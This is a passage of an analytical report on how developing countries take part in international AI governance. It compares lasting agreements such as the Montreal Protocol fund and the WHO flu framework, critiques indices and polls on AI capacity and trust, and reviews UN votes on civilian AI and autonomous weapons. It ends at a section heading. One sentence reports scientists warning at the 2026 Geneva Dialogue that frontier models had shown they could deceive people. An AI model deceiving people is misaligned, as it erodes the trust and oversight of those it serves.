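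In London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million, with up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The London amendments state that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations will depend on the promised money and technology. Donors that failed to pay would therefore have a weaker case for demanding that developing countries comply.

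Wealthier countries pay into the fund according to the UN's scale of assessments, but they don't control the spending. The fund's Executive Committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from wealthier ones. The committee tries to reach consensus, and if that fails, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. A proposal backed by all seven wealthier members but only three developing ones would fail, even though ten of the fourteen votes is more than two-thirds.

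The fund has lasted more than three decades, and the parties set its budget for 2024 to 2026 at $965 million. It continued operating in the 1990s when Russia and several of its neighbours fell behind on their payments. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and other scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. China had taken the fund's money to stop making CFCs, so payment alone had not secured compliance, which also required instruments that could detect violations from another country.

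### Virus samples for vaccines

Laboratories around the world send flu viruses to a WHO network, which uses them to choose strains for vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia, where bird flu had killed dozens of people, stopped sending samples after its government learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia would have had to buy that vaccine, and in a pandemic it might not have got any. Governments were still negotiating over the dispute during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply.

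WHO's members, each with one vote in its assembly, adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Countries share virus samples through a WHO network, and companies that receive them sign contracts with WHO. A vaccine maker must choose at least two commitments from a list of six. For example, it can donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, or reserve 10 percent for WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also together pay half of its running costs, a share of about $28 million a year based on 2010 figures. WHO's director-general manages the money with advice from 18 experts, three from each of WHO's six regions.

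The framework is not legally binding on governments, though companies are bound by the contracts they sign. It has lasted fifteen years, but no flu pandemic has tested the vaccine promises in that time (the framework doesn't cover coronaviruses such as the one that causes Covid-19). The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO. A government's exit doesn't directly cut off company funding, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run one of the network's main laboratories, and its expertise would be hard to replace.

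Technology has weakened the bargain too. The framework covers physical samples, but a laboratory can increasingly work from a virus's genetic sequence, which anyone can send by email. A company that needs only the sequence may never have to sign a contract.

### What the lasting agreements share

In all four cases, developing countries could withhold something that others wanted. Indonesia had virus samples, and China and India could have undone the protection of the ozone layer. Brazil and Argentina each had nuclear plants that the other wanted to inspect. None of these countries needed to lead the world in the technology, but a general appeal to fairness would probably have achieved less. Indonesia's complaint about vaccines led to negotiations when it stopped sharing samples.

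The voting rules also protect the weaker members. OPANAL gives each state one vote, ABACC splits its commission evenly between Argentina and Brazil, and the ozone fund requires a majority of both developing and developed countries. The flu framework differs somewhat because WHO's members adopted the rules but companies decide which commitments to accept. Most of the money comes by formula or from the members themselves, so the work doesn't depend on winning a new grant each year. ABACC does best on the four tests of durability, and OPANAL passes the staff-and-equipment test only with the IAEA's help.

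However, these lessons come only from agreements that lasted. Many proposals for controlling technology failed, starting with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. A failed agreement could also have had equal votes and a sensible budget, so the four successes alone can't show which features made them last. They do show that such agreements are possible, and that none of the four requires its members to trust one another from the start.

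### Where the comparison with AI fails

Writers on AI often reason from earlier agreements. Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that they argue mainly by analogy when they predict that developing countries could shape international AI rules. But the climate and drug-patent deals they cite provide little evidence about whether an AI agreement would last.

Others borrow the nuclear institutions directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes creating an international agency to check how countries regulate frontier AI, and barring those that fall short from importing advanced chips. (The NPT is the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.) Mauricio Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), thinks chips could make checking feasible. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the difficulties would be no worse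 than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, was more sceptical in "Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence" (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2023).

The case for controlling chips is reasonable for large training runs, which need thousands of them in one or a few places, but it fails once the model exists. ABACC can count nuclear material, and if someone steals uranium, the count comes up short. A trained model is a file that someone can copy without leaving anything missing for an inspector to find. Controls on chips would also miss much of the fine-tuning of downloaded models. Members of the flu framework have already met a mild version of the copying problem with genetic sequences and have not solved it.

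Chesterman's point that a few firms choose what frontier AI to build would also apply in part to vaccines and refrigerants, so private ownership sets AI apart less than it seems to. WHO dealt with the vaccine makers by contract, and a group of developing countries could perhaps do the same with AI developers, offering test data in their languages in exchange for access to models. But Indonesia's samples were hard to replace, whereas a developer can usually release its model without a Swahili safety test. The chemical companies also had an incentive that AI companies lack, because they could stop selling CFCs and sell the substitutes, while an AI company's most profitable model may be the one that worries governments most.

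The older agreements also covered things that could be measured, such as kilograms of uranium, tonnes of CFCs or a tenth of a vaccine maker's output. Governments have no agreed measure of whether an AI model is safe. Two laboratories can give the same model different instructions and tools and reach opposite conclusions about what it can do. Even the nuclear treaties had trouble with definitions. Article 18 of the Tlatelolco treaty permits explosions for peaceful purposes, even with devices similar to those in nuclear weapons, while Article 5 defines a weapon partly by its suitability for war. Argentina and Brazil ended their version of that dispute in 1991 by giving up all nuclear explosions. An AI agreement might need a similarly blunt rule, such as a limit on computing power, which would restrict some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Countries in the UN talks on autonomous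 weapons have also persistently disagreed over definitions.

Speed may be the hardest difference to overcome. An international standards body certified ABACC's new method for sampling uranium gas in 2019, but ABACC's inspectors did not use it routinely until 2024. An AI test that took five years to reach inspectors would arrive several generations of models too late. The flu negotiations took four years, and Tlatelolco took 27 to bring in the countries that mattered most.

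Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals already on its list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the wealthier countries. The change normally binds all parties six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify a new treaty. An AI agreement could let its members update tests or thresholds in the same way. But governments would have to accept in advance that others might outvote them, and six months is still long compared with the time between new models.

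## Counts of membership and capacity, and surveys of public trust

Researchers have mostly counted the declarations each government has signed, the rules it has adopted and the computers on its territory, because they can't yet study AI arrangements over decades, as they can with ABACC. Pollsters have also asked the public who they trust to regulate AI.

### Signatures and seats

*Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), funded by Chinese state science programmes, scored 40 countries on their readiness to deal with dangers from AI. It measured each government's part in international cooperation by whether it had endorsed four texts (the Bletchley declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement and two declarations on military AI, from 2023 and 2024) and attended the first meeting of the International Network in November 2024. Six governments had done all five: the United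 States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Of these, only Singapore is a developing country on the UN's lists.

The World Internet Conference later reported this as six countries that had "signed" all five. Zeng co-led that report too, so it isn't independent confirmation. One of the five was a meeting, which can't be signed. Only eight of the 40 countries attended it, so at most eight could have scored five.

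Fifteen of the 40 countries had none of the five items, and nine of those were European, including Belgium, Denmark and Sweden. The European Union signed at Bletchley, but its members got credit only if they also signed separately, so a zero doesn't always mean that a country was left out. The sample is also a poor guide to Africa because its only African country is South Africa, which scored zero. It omits Kenya, which belongs to the International Network.

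Argentina came thirteenth in the overall ranking, ahead of Italy and India, although it had none of the five items. Zeng and colleagues counted its Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security as a national AI safety institution. The government presented the unit as a tool against cybercrime, and a police unit's use of AI is very different from a laboratory's testing of it.

In 2024, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI estimated how many of the 193 UN members had joined seven major AI initiatives. In this estimate, which Chesterman cites, only the G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. UNCTAD repeated the figure of 118 in 2025. One of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so only the G7's seven members could have joined them all. Others came from groups with limited membership, such as the G20 and the OECD,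 a group of mostly wealthy countries. The count excluded the UN's own work on AI and purely regional agreements, in which many of the 118 take part.

The figure of 118 is also out of date. It implies that 75 UN members had joined at least one of the initiatives, but 88 countries signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, so at least a dozen of the signatories must have come from the 118. These countries are no longer outsiders on paper, but only because they signed a non-binding declaration.

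### Rules on paper and in use

A larger study, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), assessed what governments do at home in 135 countries. Local researchers collected more than 68,000 pieces of data covering November 2023 to September 2025. The index scores each country out of 100 on its policies for matters such as safety, workers' rights and the government's own use of AI, and on whether it carries those policies out. Canadian and British aid paid for much of the work.

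Of the 135 governments, 126 have made some commitment to responsible AI, but the average score on the index is about 35. Where a country had an active policy on a subject in the index, the researchers found evidence of implementation in 55 percent of cases overall and 45 percent in the Global South. Binding rules covered 22 percent of cases in the South and 58 percent in the North. The EU's AI Act alone accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries have gained since the first edition of the index.

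These are percentages of cases, not countries, so a government with policies on ten subjects counts ten times as much as a government with a policy on one. The researchers could record only what they could find, so a ministry that enforces its rules but publishes little may appear inactive. The index covers national policy, not whether governments work with one another.

The two forewords to the index explain the gap between South and North differently. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme attributes it to a shortage of money, infrastructure, technical staff and bargaining power. Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, thinks the main problem is weak bargaining power, because these countries depend on technology they can't replace, and that legal skill has little to do with it. The percentages fit both accounts. Joint training and shared testing tools should help if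 Opp is right, but if Dhar is right, trained regulators will still give way to the companies unless several countries set the same terms.

Dhar's example is Peru, which he says has written one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South. Zeng and colleagues ranked Peru last of their 40 countries and listed no AI safety law for it. Most of the laws they listed deal with cybersecurity. A government's rank could change a lot depending on whether the researchers were looking for protection from hackers or from unfair decisions.

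Governments can also get credit for very little when policies are merely counted. In April 2026 South Africa published a draft AI policy, then quickly withdrew it when readers found that it cited sources an AI system had invented. A table by Cai and Guan still lists the draft as the country's national strategy.

### Where the computing power is

The most common measure of computing capacity is the number of data centres. Cai and Guan count 4,438 in the United States, about 500 each in Germany and the United Kingdom, 296 in India, 214 in Brazil and about 260 in all of Africa. Nigeria has 28, Kenya 19 and Rwanda three.

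By this measure China, with about 369 data centres, has less capacity than Germany, which can't be right, since China trains frontier models. The count treats a small building of office servers the same as a site with 100,000 AI chips. It also records where a building is but not who controls it. Microsoft has expanded its cloud services in South Africa, Kenya and Indonesia, and Huawei and Alibaba supply computing across Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. A regulator in Nairobi may therefore need a foreign company's permission to use a local data centre.

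Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify was in the United States and about 15 percent was in China, leaving about a tenth for all other countries, including Japan and those in Europe. These shares are rough because Epoch could identify only a minority of the world's AI computing power, and owners may hide some clusters. According to figures cited by the World Internet Conference, 75 percent of the most powerful supercomputers are in the Global North and less than 1 percent are in Africa, though many supercomputers are used for weather forecasting or physics simulations rather than for training AI.

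Price makes the gap harder to close. AI chips often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost developed countries, relative to income per person, according to the same report. About 27 percent of people in low-income countries are online, compared with 93 percent in high-income countries, so poorer countries produce less of the data that developers use to build and test models in local languages.

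These shares are a better guide to who can build a frontier model than to who can test one, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training it. India's national AI programme has more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, which is plenty for a serious testing laboratory. Kenya could rent the computing power for a test in Swahili, if it had the staff to run the test. But the rented machines would probably belong to an American or Chinese company, whose government could order it to cut Kenya off.

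### The Fudan typology and Vietnam

Cai and Guan sort countries in the global South by capability and aims. They grade each country's capability as low, medium or medium-high, based on its infrastructure, research, investment, skilled people and regulators. They use no "high" grade because they think virtually no country in the South comes close to the United States or China on all five. They then use each government's strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships to judge what it wants. The combinations of capability and aims give four main types of country.

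| Type | Capability | Usual approach | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium | Makes AI part of development policy | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Uses non-binding regional guidance to stay flexible | Malaysia, Indonesia, Vietnam |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | Builds its own computing capacity and promotes its own rules | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia |
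| Externally embedded | Low | Adopts rules from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Fiji, Cambodia, Uruguay |

The typology is meant to predict government behavior. A rule-balancing country would be expected to prefer guidelines to laws, because guidelines let it adjust as American, Chinese and European rules change. Cai and Guan put Vietnam in this group and wrote in July 2026 that the country had no dedicated framework for regulating AI.

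But Vietnam had passed a comprehensive AI law of 35 articles on 10 December 2025, and the law firm Hogan Lovells lists it as in force from 1 March 2026. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, notes in *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law Foundation and Outlook* (2026) that many of its terms resemble those of the EU's AI Act, though the two laws differ in many places. That makes Vietnam look more like a medium-capability country that accepts stricter rules in return for market access and legitimacy, a category Cai and Guan mention in their full scheme but leave out of the four main types.

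The original label is defensible because Vietnam has, for now, kept much of the flexibility that a guideline would have given it. In *First-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence approved* (2025), Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology says the law aims to balance controlling risk with promoting innovation. Most existing AI systems have until March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance have until September 2027. According to Baker McKenzie, the government has yet to clarify several vague points.

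Cai and Guan also allow for countries that mix types across issues, and say that their categories describe policy around 2025 rather than a permanent identity. This is sensible, but it makes the typology hard to disprove, since almost any unexpected case can count as a mixture. The capability grades also have exceptions. Uruguay, which they class as externally embedded, ranks 55th in the government AI readiness index they use, ahead of Mexico, which ranks 77th but is classed as sovereignty-shaping.

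Cai and Guan discuss about 22 of the South's more than 150 economies. Their typology is useful for guessing what a government will ask for in a negotiation, but Vietnam's case shows why it is worth checking that government's laws before relying on the guess. Cai and Guan think a binding ASEAN rule would fail in the weakest member state, so ASEAN is likely to keep to guidelines. But companies may soon have to follow a law in Vietnam while Indonesia offers only guidance.

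### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Governments may find it easier to join a scheme led by the European Union, the United States or China if their citizens trust whoever leads it. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked about this trust in 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). It interviewed about 28,000 adults outside the United States in early 2025 and surveyed Americans separately, using nationally representative samples. Interviewers mostly phoned people in wealthier countries and visited them in developing ones, where an online survey would miss the many people who are offline.

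Across the countries surveyed, a median of 53 percent of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. A median of 55 percent trusted their own country to do so, ranging from 22 percent in Greece to 89 percent in India. In Indonesia, the figure was 74 percent.

The medians are a weak guide to opinion in developing countries. Only nine of the 25 countries surveyed are developing ones: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye. The other sixteen are wealthier states, mainly European countries and their allies. The median is the result for the country ranked thirteenth, so it could still be 27 percent even if most people in all nine developing countries trusted China.

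Many respondents also knew little about AI. Only 14 percent of Indians and 12 percent of Kenyans said they had heard a lot about it, compared with about half of Americans. Many of the 89 percent of Indians who say they trust India to regulate AI are probably expressing confidence in their government generally. That confidence may be real, but it could fall quickly after a scandal, and it doesn't show that people would accept any particular rule.

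Online polls also leave out people who don't use the internet. Cai and Guan cite Stanford University figures showing that about 80 percent of Indonesians view AI positively, among the highest shares anywhere. The figures come from an online poll by the company Ipsos, and about 27 percent of Indonesians don't use the internet. In Kenya, an online poll would miss about two-thirds of the population. The people it missed would be poorer and more rural on average, and they may have the most to lose when an automated welfare system makes a mistake.

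Pew asked about people's own country and three outside powers, but not about the African Union, ASEAN, the United Nations or a group of developing countries acting together. Its results therefore can't show how much public support South–South cooperation would have.

### Signatures and influence

Zeng and colleagues counted how many of five items of international cooperation on AI safety each government had. China and Indonesia each had two, while Singapore and the United States each had all five. These equal scores do not reflect influence over how companies build frontier models, since Indonesia has less say than China, and Singapore less than the United States. The count covers only whether a government signed or attended, so a government that wrote a text scores the same as one that received it the week before signing.

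Cai and Guan argue that developing countries have the most say in bodies such as the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions on AI are not binding, and the least in the technical committees and export-control talks that decide what companies can build and sell. A country could therefore join more initiatives every year without gaining any influence over the decisions that affect it most. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, but signing may not give them that influence either.

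Influence is easier to see in what a government changed, such as a clause it got into an agreement or a language it added to a test, than in a count of memberships. Any index would count Kenya's membership of the International Network as one seat. Judging whether that seat matters would require finding out who chose the models and wrote the questions when the members tested AI systems together.

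## Votes and negotiations at the United Nations

Every member of the UN General Assembly has one vote, so Kenya's vote counts as much as the United States'. The Assembly's resolutions on AI aren't binding, and a government gives up little by supporting one. But governments can also vote against a resolution or abstain, and many explain why. A recorded vote is therefore better evidence of a government's position than its signature on a summit declaration.

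Large majorities of developing countries have supported resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023, though no treaty has followed. On civilian AI, developing countries joined a worldwide consensus in 2024 but split in 2026 over a text that Russia proposed.

### The consensus of 2024

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. The United States led it, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it, according to Mills's *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (2026). It called for safe, secure and trustworthy AI that respects human rights and narrows the digital divide. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries gain access to AI. The United States was among its backers, who numbered 140 according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026).

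Both resolutions passed without a vote, which usually means that the drafters had removed anything a country would have voted against. Both also left out military uses. Developing countries could co-sponsor the two texts without making commitments or offending anyone, so the long lists of sponsors show little more than a wish to be involved.

### The Scientific Panel

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments. Resolution 79/325 set the terms for both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. According to the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, the Panel's job is to assess existing research on the opportunities and risks of AI. The Panel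 has no mandate to inspect companies or set rules. Its co-chairs are Maria Ressa of the Philippines and Yoshua Bengio of Canada.

The Assembly approved the panel's forty members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's European allies all voted in favour. The panel only reviews research, but the United States opposed it less than two years after leading the Assembly's first AI resolution under the previous administration.

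The Panel has so far continued despite a great power's objection, though it first met only in March 2026. The vote was also less lopsided than it looks, because 72 of the 193 members did not vote. Some small missions can't staff every meeting, and some governments may have stayed away to avoid annoying Washington, but the count doesn't distinguish between them.

Funding has been harder to get than votes. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. The fund remains a proposal, and even if fully funded, it would equal about 1 percent of private AI investment in the United States in 2025.

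### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The EU's diplomatic service puts the figure at more than 170 in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (EEAS, 2026). By either count, most of the 118 countries that belonged to none of the seven major AI initiatives in 2024 must have sent delegations.

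Developing countries had already stated their priorities in January, when the G77 raised its members' lack of infrastructure, internet connections and skills, and asked that governments stay at the centre of the process. Campaigners from the South wanted more pressure on companies. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) contains five demands, none of them about testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. They include an end to "AI extractivism", publicly owned computing power, and "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle from climate talks that richer countries should carry heavier duties.

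The organisers framed the session on safety around interoperability, meaning how to make different countries' rules compatible. According to Orembo, this left little room to discuss what safety is. Scientists warned that frontier models had shown they could deceive people. A middle group of governments wanted compatible systems based on common standards. Most governments from the South talked about power and capacity. Pakistan's delegate said that a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards, and South Africa demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that concentrating AI infrastructure in a few places also concentrates the evidence about AI's risks.

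Costa Rica's point is the most useful of the three for safety. Where nobody runs tests, failures go unrecorded, and people can easily mistake the lack of a record for safety. The remedy is to run tests in more places. South Africa's demand is harder to act on until somebody specifies which rules should differ and how.

The UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report, which it presented at the Dialogue, supports part of Costa Rica's argument. The panel found that AI's risks fall disproportionately on the Global South because of weak domestic infrastructure and dependence on foreign technology, and that AI systems are least predictable in places with few resources.

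Orembo's account covers only a handful of speeches from a meeting of more than 160 delegations, and Orembo has long argued that safety talks neglect the Global South. A government that used its short speech to ask for computing power may also worry about cyberattacks.

The official summary is weaker evidence than a resolution because the co-chairs wrote it and no government had to agree to its wording. According to CADE, its recurring themes were the AI gap between countries, the need for capacity and infrastructure, the protection of human rights and children, and international cooperation. According to the summary, developing countries should also be able to develop, shape and govern AI, as well as use it. That is close to what the G77 asked for in January, but nobody at the Dialogue had to promise money for it.

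The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027. The South Centre objects that neither Geneva nor New York is easy for delegates from poor countries to reach, because of travel and visas, and wants the third Dialogue held in the South. In its statement to the first Dialogue, *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), it asked governments to back their commitments with financing and measurable progress.

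### What the UN proposed for South–South cooperation

Before the Dialogue, the UN Office for South-South Cooperation offered to study how developing countries could help one another with AI. Its April concept note, *Anchoring South-South and triangular cooperation in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), proposes a "foresight" exercise on how AI could develop over the next 10 to 15 years in a selected group of countries, including some of the poorest and some small island states. It lists shared computing power, regional digital markets and schemes for skilled workers to move between countries as examples of possible cooperation.

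Under the plan, UNOSSC would publish a paper and hold a meeting with interested governments by the end of June, then help assemble a list of possible projects by the end of September. UNOSSC offered to bring experts together, run the discussions and circulate the results, but not to pay for computers or testers.

The proposal covers only civilian uses. Its research questions are mainly about development and access, and its examples do not include joint safety testing. The proposal would give developing countries a better idea of what to cooperate on, but they would have to find the funding themselves.

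### The American and Chinese positions

The United States and China set out opposing views on AI governance at the UN Security Council in September 2026. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI and objected to shifting responsibility onto international organisations. China called for restrictions and close cooperation in the name of safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "some major powers" of trying to keep their lead through monopoly. President Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead.

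Both positions suit the countries that hold them. The leader in a technology has less reason to accept common limits, and the runner-up can ask for limits that would slow the leader down while winning friends among countries that feel left out. China's speech is evidence that it wants developing countries' support, but not that it would let foreign inspectors into a Chinese company's data centre.

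### The vote on Russia's draft

In November 2026 Russia submitted a draft on AI to the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every UN member. The draft affirmed the UN's role in discussing civilian AI, supported the Panel and the Dialogue, and warned against a few companies and states monopolising the technology. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release. Russian outlets give 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

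Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored Russia's draft resolution on AI, and Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural.

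The votes don't fit a split between the South and the West. At most 79 of the G77's 134 members can have voted for Russia's draft, so at least 55 did not. At the same session, the committee approved a text on trade by 134 votes to 3, so at least 55 governments supported that text but not Russia's. Most of these were probably developing countries, which have long voted together on trade.

Governments' explanations of their votes are more informative than the totals. Cuba said that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and in setting the rules for it. Mexico voted in favour but asked everyone to respect the mandates that the Assembly had given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. Its objection to the draft was quite different from Washington's, as Zambia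 wanted the Dialogue to work but doubted that its own officials could take part properly.

The vote therefore shows that developing countries have no agreed position on Russia's text, and probably none on how the UN should handle AI. It doesn't show that 57 governments oppose a UN role, since most of Europe had voted for the Panel nine months earlier.

### Regional positions on autonomous weapons

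Developing countries have been more united on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus.

Regional groups began to take common positions in 2023. That February, Costa Rica hosted a conference of Latin American and Caribbean governments in Belén. Their communiqué called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. In Trinidad and Tobago that September, the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted a declaration with the same aim. West African governments followed in April 2024 with the Freetown communiqué, from a conference in Sierra Leone.

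These texts are some of the clearest examples of South–South cooperation on the dangers of AI, since developing countries hosted the meetings and agreed the positions among themselves. But they are only statements, and none created an agency like OPANAL, provided a budget or banned the weapons in the region. Most of the governments involved were not about to build autonomous weapons, so they gave up little by making the promise. But they could well be attacked with such weapons, which gave them a real interest in a treaty.

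A shared position can help small countries in particular. A Caribbean government with two or three diplomats in Geneva can't follow every session on every weapon, but it can let a neighbour speak for the group. The groups also seem to have advanced the talks. By November 2025, 46 countries had said that the draft text in Geneva was a sufficient basis for negotiations, with Angola, Mozambique and Nigeria among the most recent to join, according to *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. During one week in March 2026, the number passed 70. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2026) notes that a group of African states was among those that joined.

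### Votes on autonomous weapons since 2023

Austria has led the campaign for a series of General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, with support from all the developing regions. The resolutions go first to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and, like the Assembly, includes every UN member.

| First Committee vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
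| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

According to the United Nations record, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, while the United States voted in favour and China was among those that abstained. In 2024 Russia again voted against, India abstained and China voted in favour. In 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against. Support seems to have recovered slightly in 2026, based on Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

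In 2023, India voted differently from most of the South, as did Mali and Niger, whose military governments were moving closer to Russia. Regional unity is therefore incomplete even on this subject. Alliances also change with the topic. Brazil has pushed for rules on autonomous weapons that Russia opposes, but voted for Russia's draft on civilian AI.

Small changes in the totals mean very little. The resolution received 164 votes in favour in November 2023 and 152 when the full Assembly voted on it a few weeks later. In 2024 the number rose between the two votes, from 161 to 166, and *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* lists Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada as the additions. Their diplomats probably missed the first vote, since five governments are unlikely to have changed their minds about autonomous weapons in a month.

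None of the three resolutions on autonomous weapons started negotiations on a treaty. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' views in a report. The 2024 resolution arranged talks in New York that were open to all UN members, including those outside the Geneva treaty (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). The 2025 resolution asked the Geneva group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations" (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025).

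On 6 November 2025, 156 governments voted for the resolution. By 12 November, only 46 had said they were ready to negotiate on the text in Geneva. Some of the others may not belong to the Geneva treaty, or their delegates may have had no instructions from home. Even so, it would be wrong to count all 156 as supporters of a treaty.

### The weapons talks of 2026

The Geneva expert group began its final year with a draft text from its Dutch chair. The group's 2023 mandate was to consider the elements of a possible agreement, not to negotiate one. By August, more than 70 countries were ready to negotiate, including 66 of the treaty's 128 members, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). That is just over half the members, which would be enough for a simple majority but far short of consensus.

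On 4 September the group adopted its final report by consensus. Nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. This was an achievement after twelve years of talks. However, the definition doesn't restrict the weapons, and the treaty's review conference in November would decide what to do next.

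Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). About 100 countries supported regulation, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so the delegates met informally. The United States asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

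Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. Brazil, Ireland and other supporters of rules softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, negotiators announced that the members would "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons and that a group of experts would report in 2028. The decision doesn't mention a binding agreement. Campaigners were disappointed, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the outcome could be seen as a glass half full or half empty. The decision goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. But Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of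 2026, and the 2028 date is only for a report.

### The summits on responsible military AI

In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on all military AI, covering weapons as well as software that suggests targets or analyses intelligence. These summits don't need consensus, because each government decides whether to endorse the final text. At The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a longer "blueprint for action", but China did not.

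The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed a non-binding declaration of principles. The United States and China did not sign. The declaration was easier to finish because no country had a veto, but this did not persuade the countries with the most advanced military AI to accept it. Support may have fallen because the principles had become more specific, or because allies of the United States were reluctant to sign without it.

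Similarly, the United States voted for the Assembly's resolution on the same subject in 2024 but against it in 2025, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation said that the resolution risked leading to a system of global governance. The resolution only provided for a three-day meeting in 2026 to exchange views. Developing countries could outvote the United States and the meeting could go ahead, but they could not make the Pentagon change anything.

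### Why bloc voting has not produced a treaty

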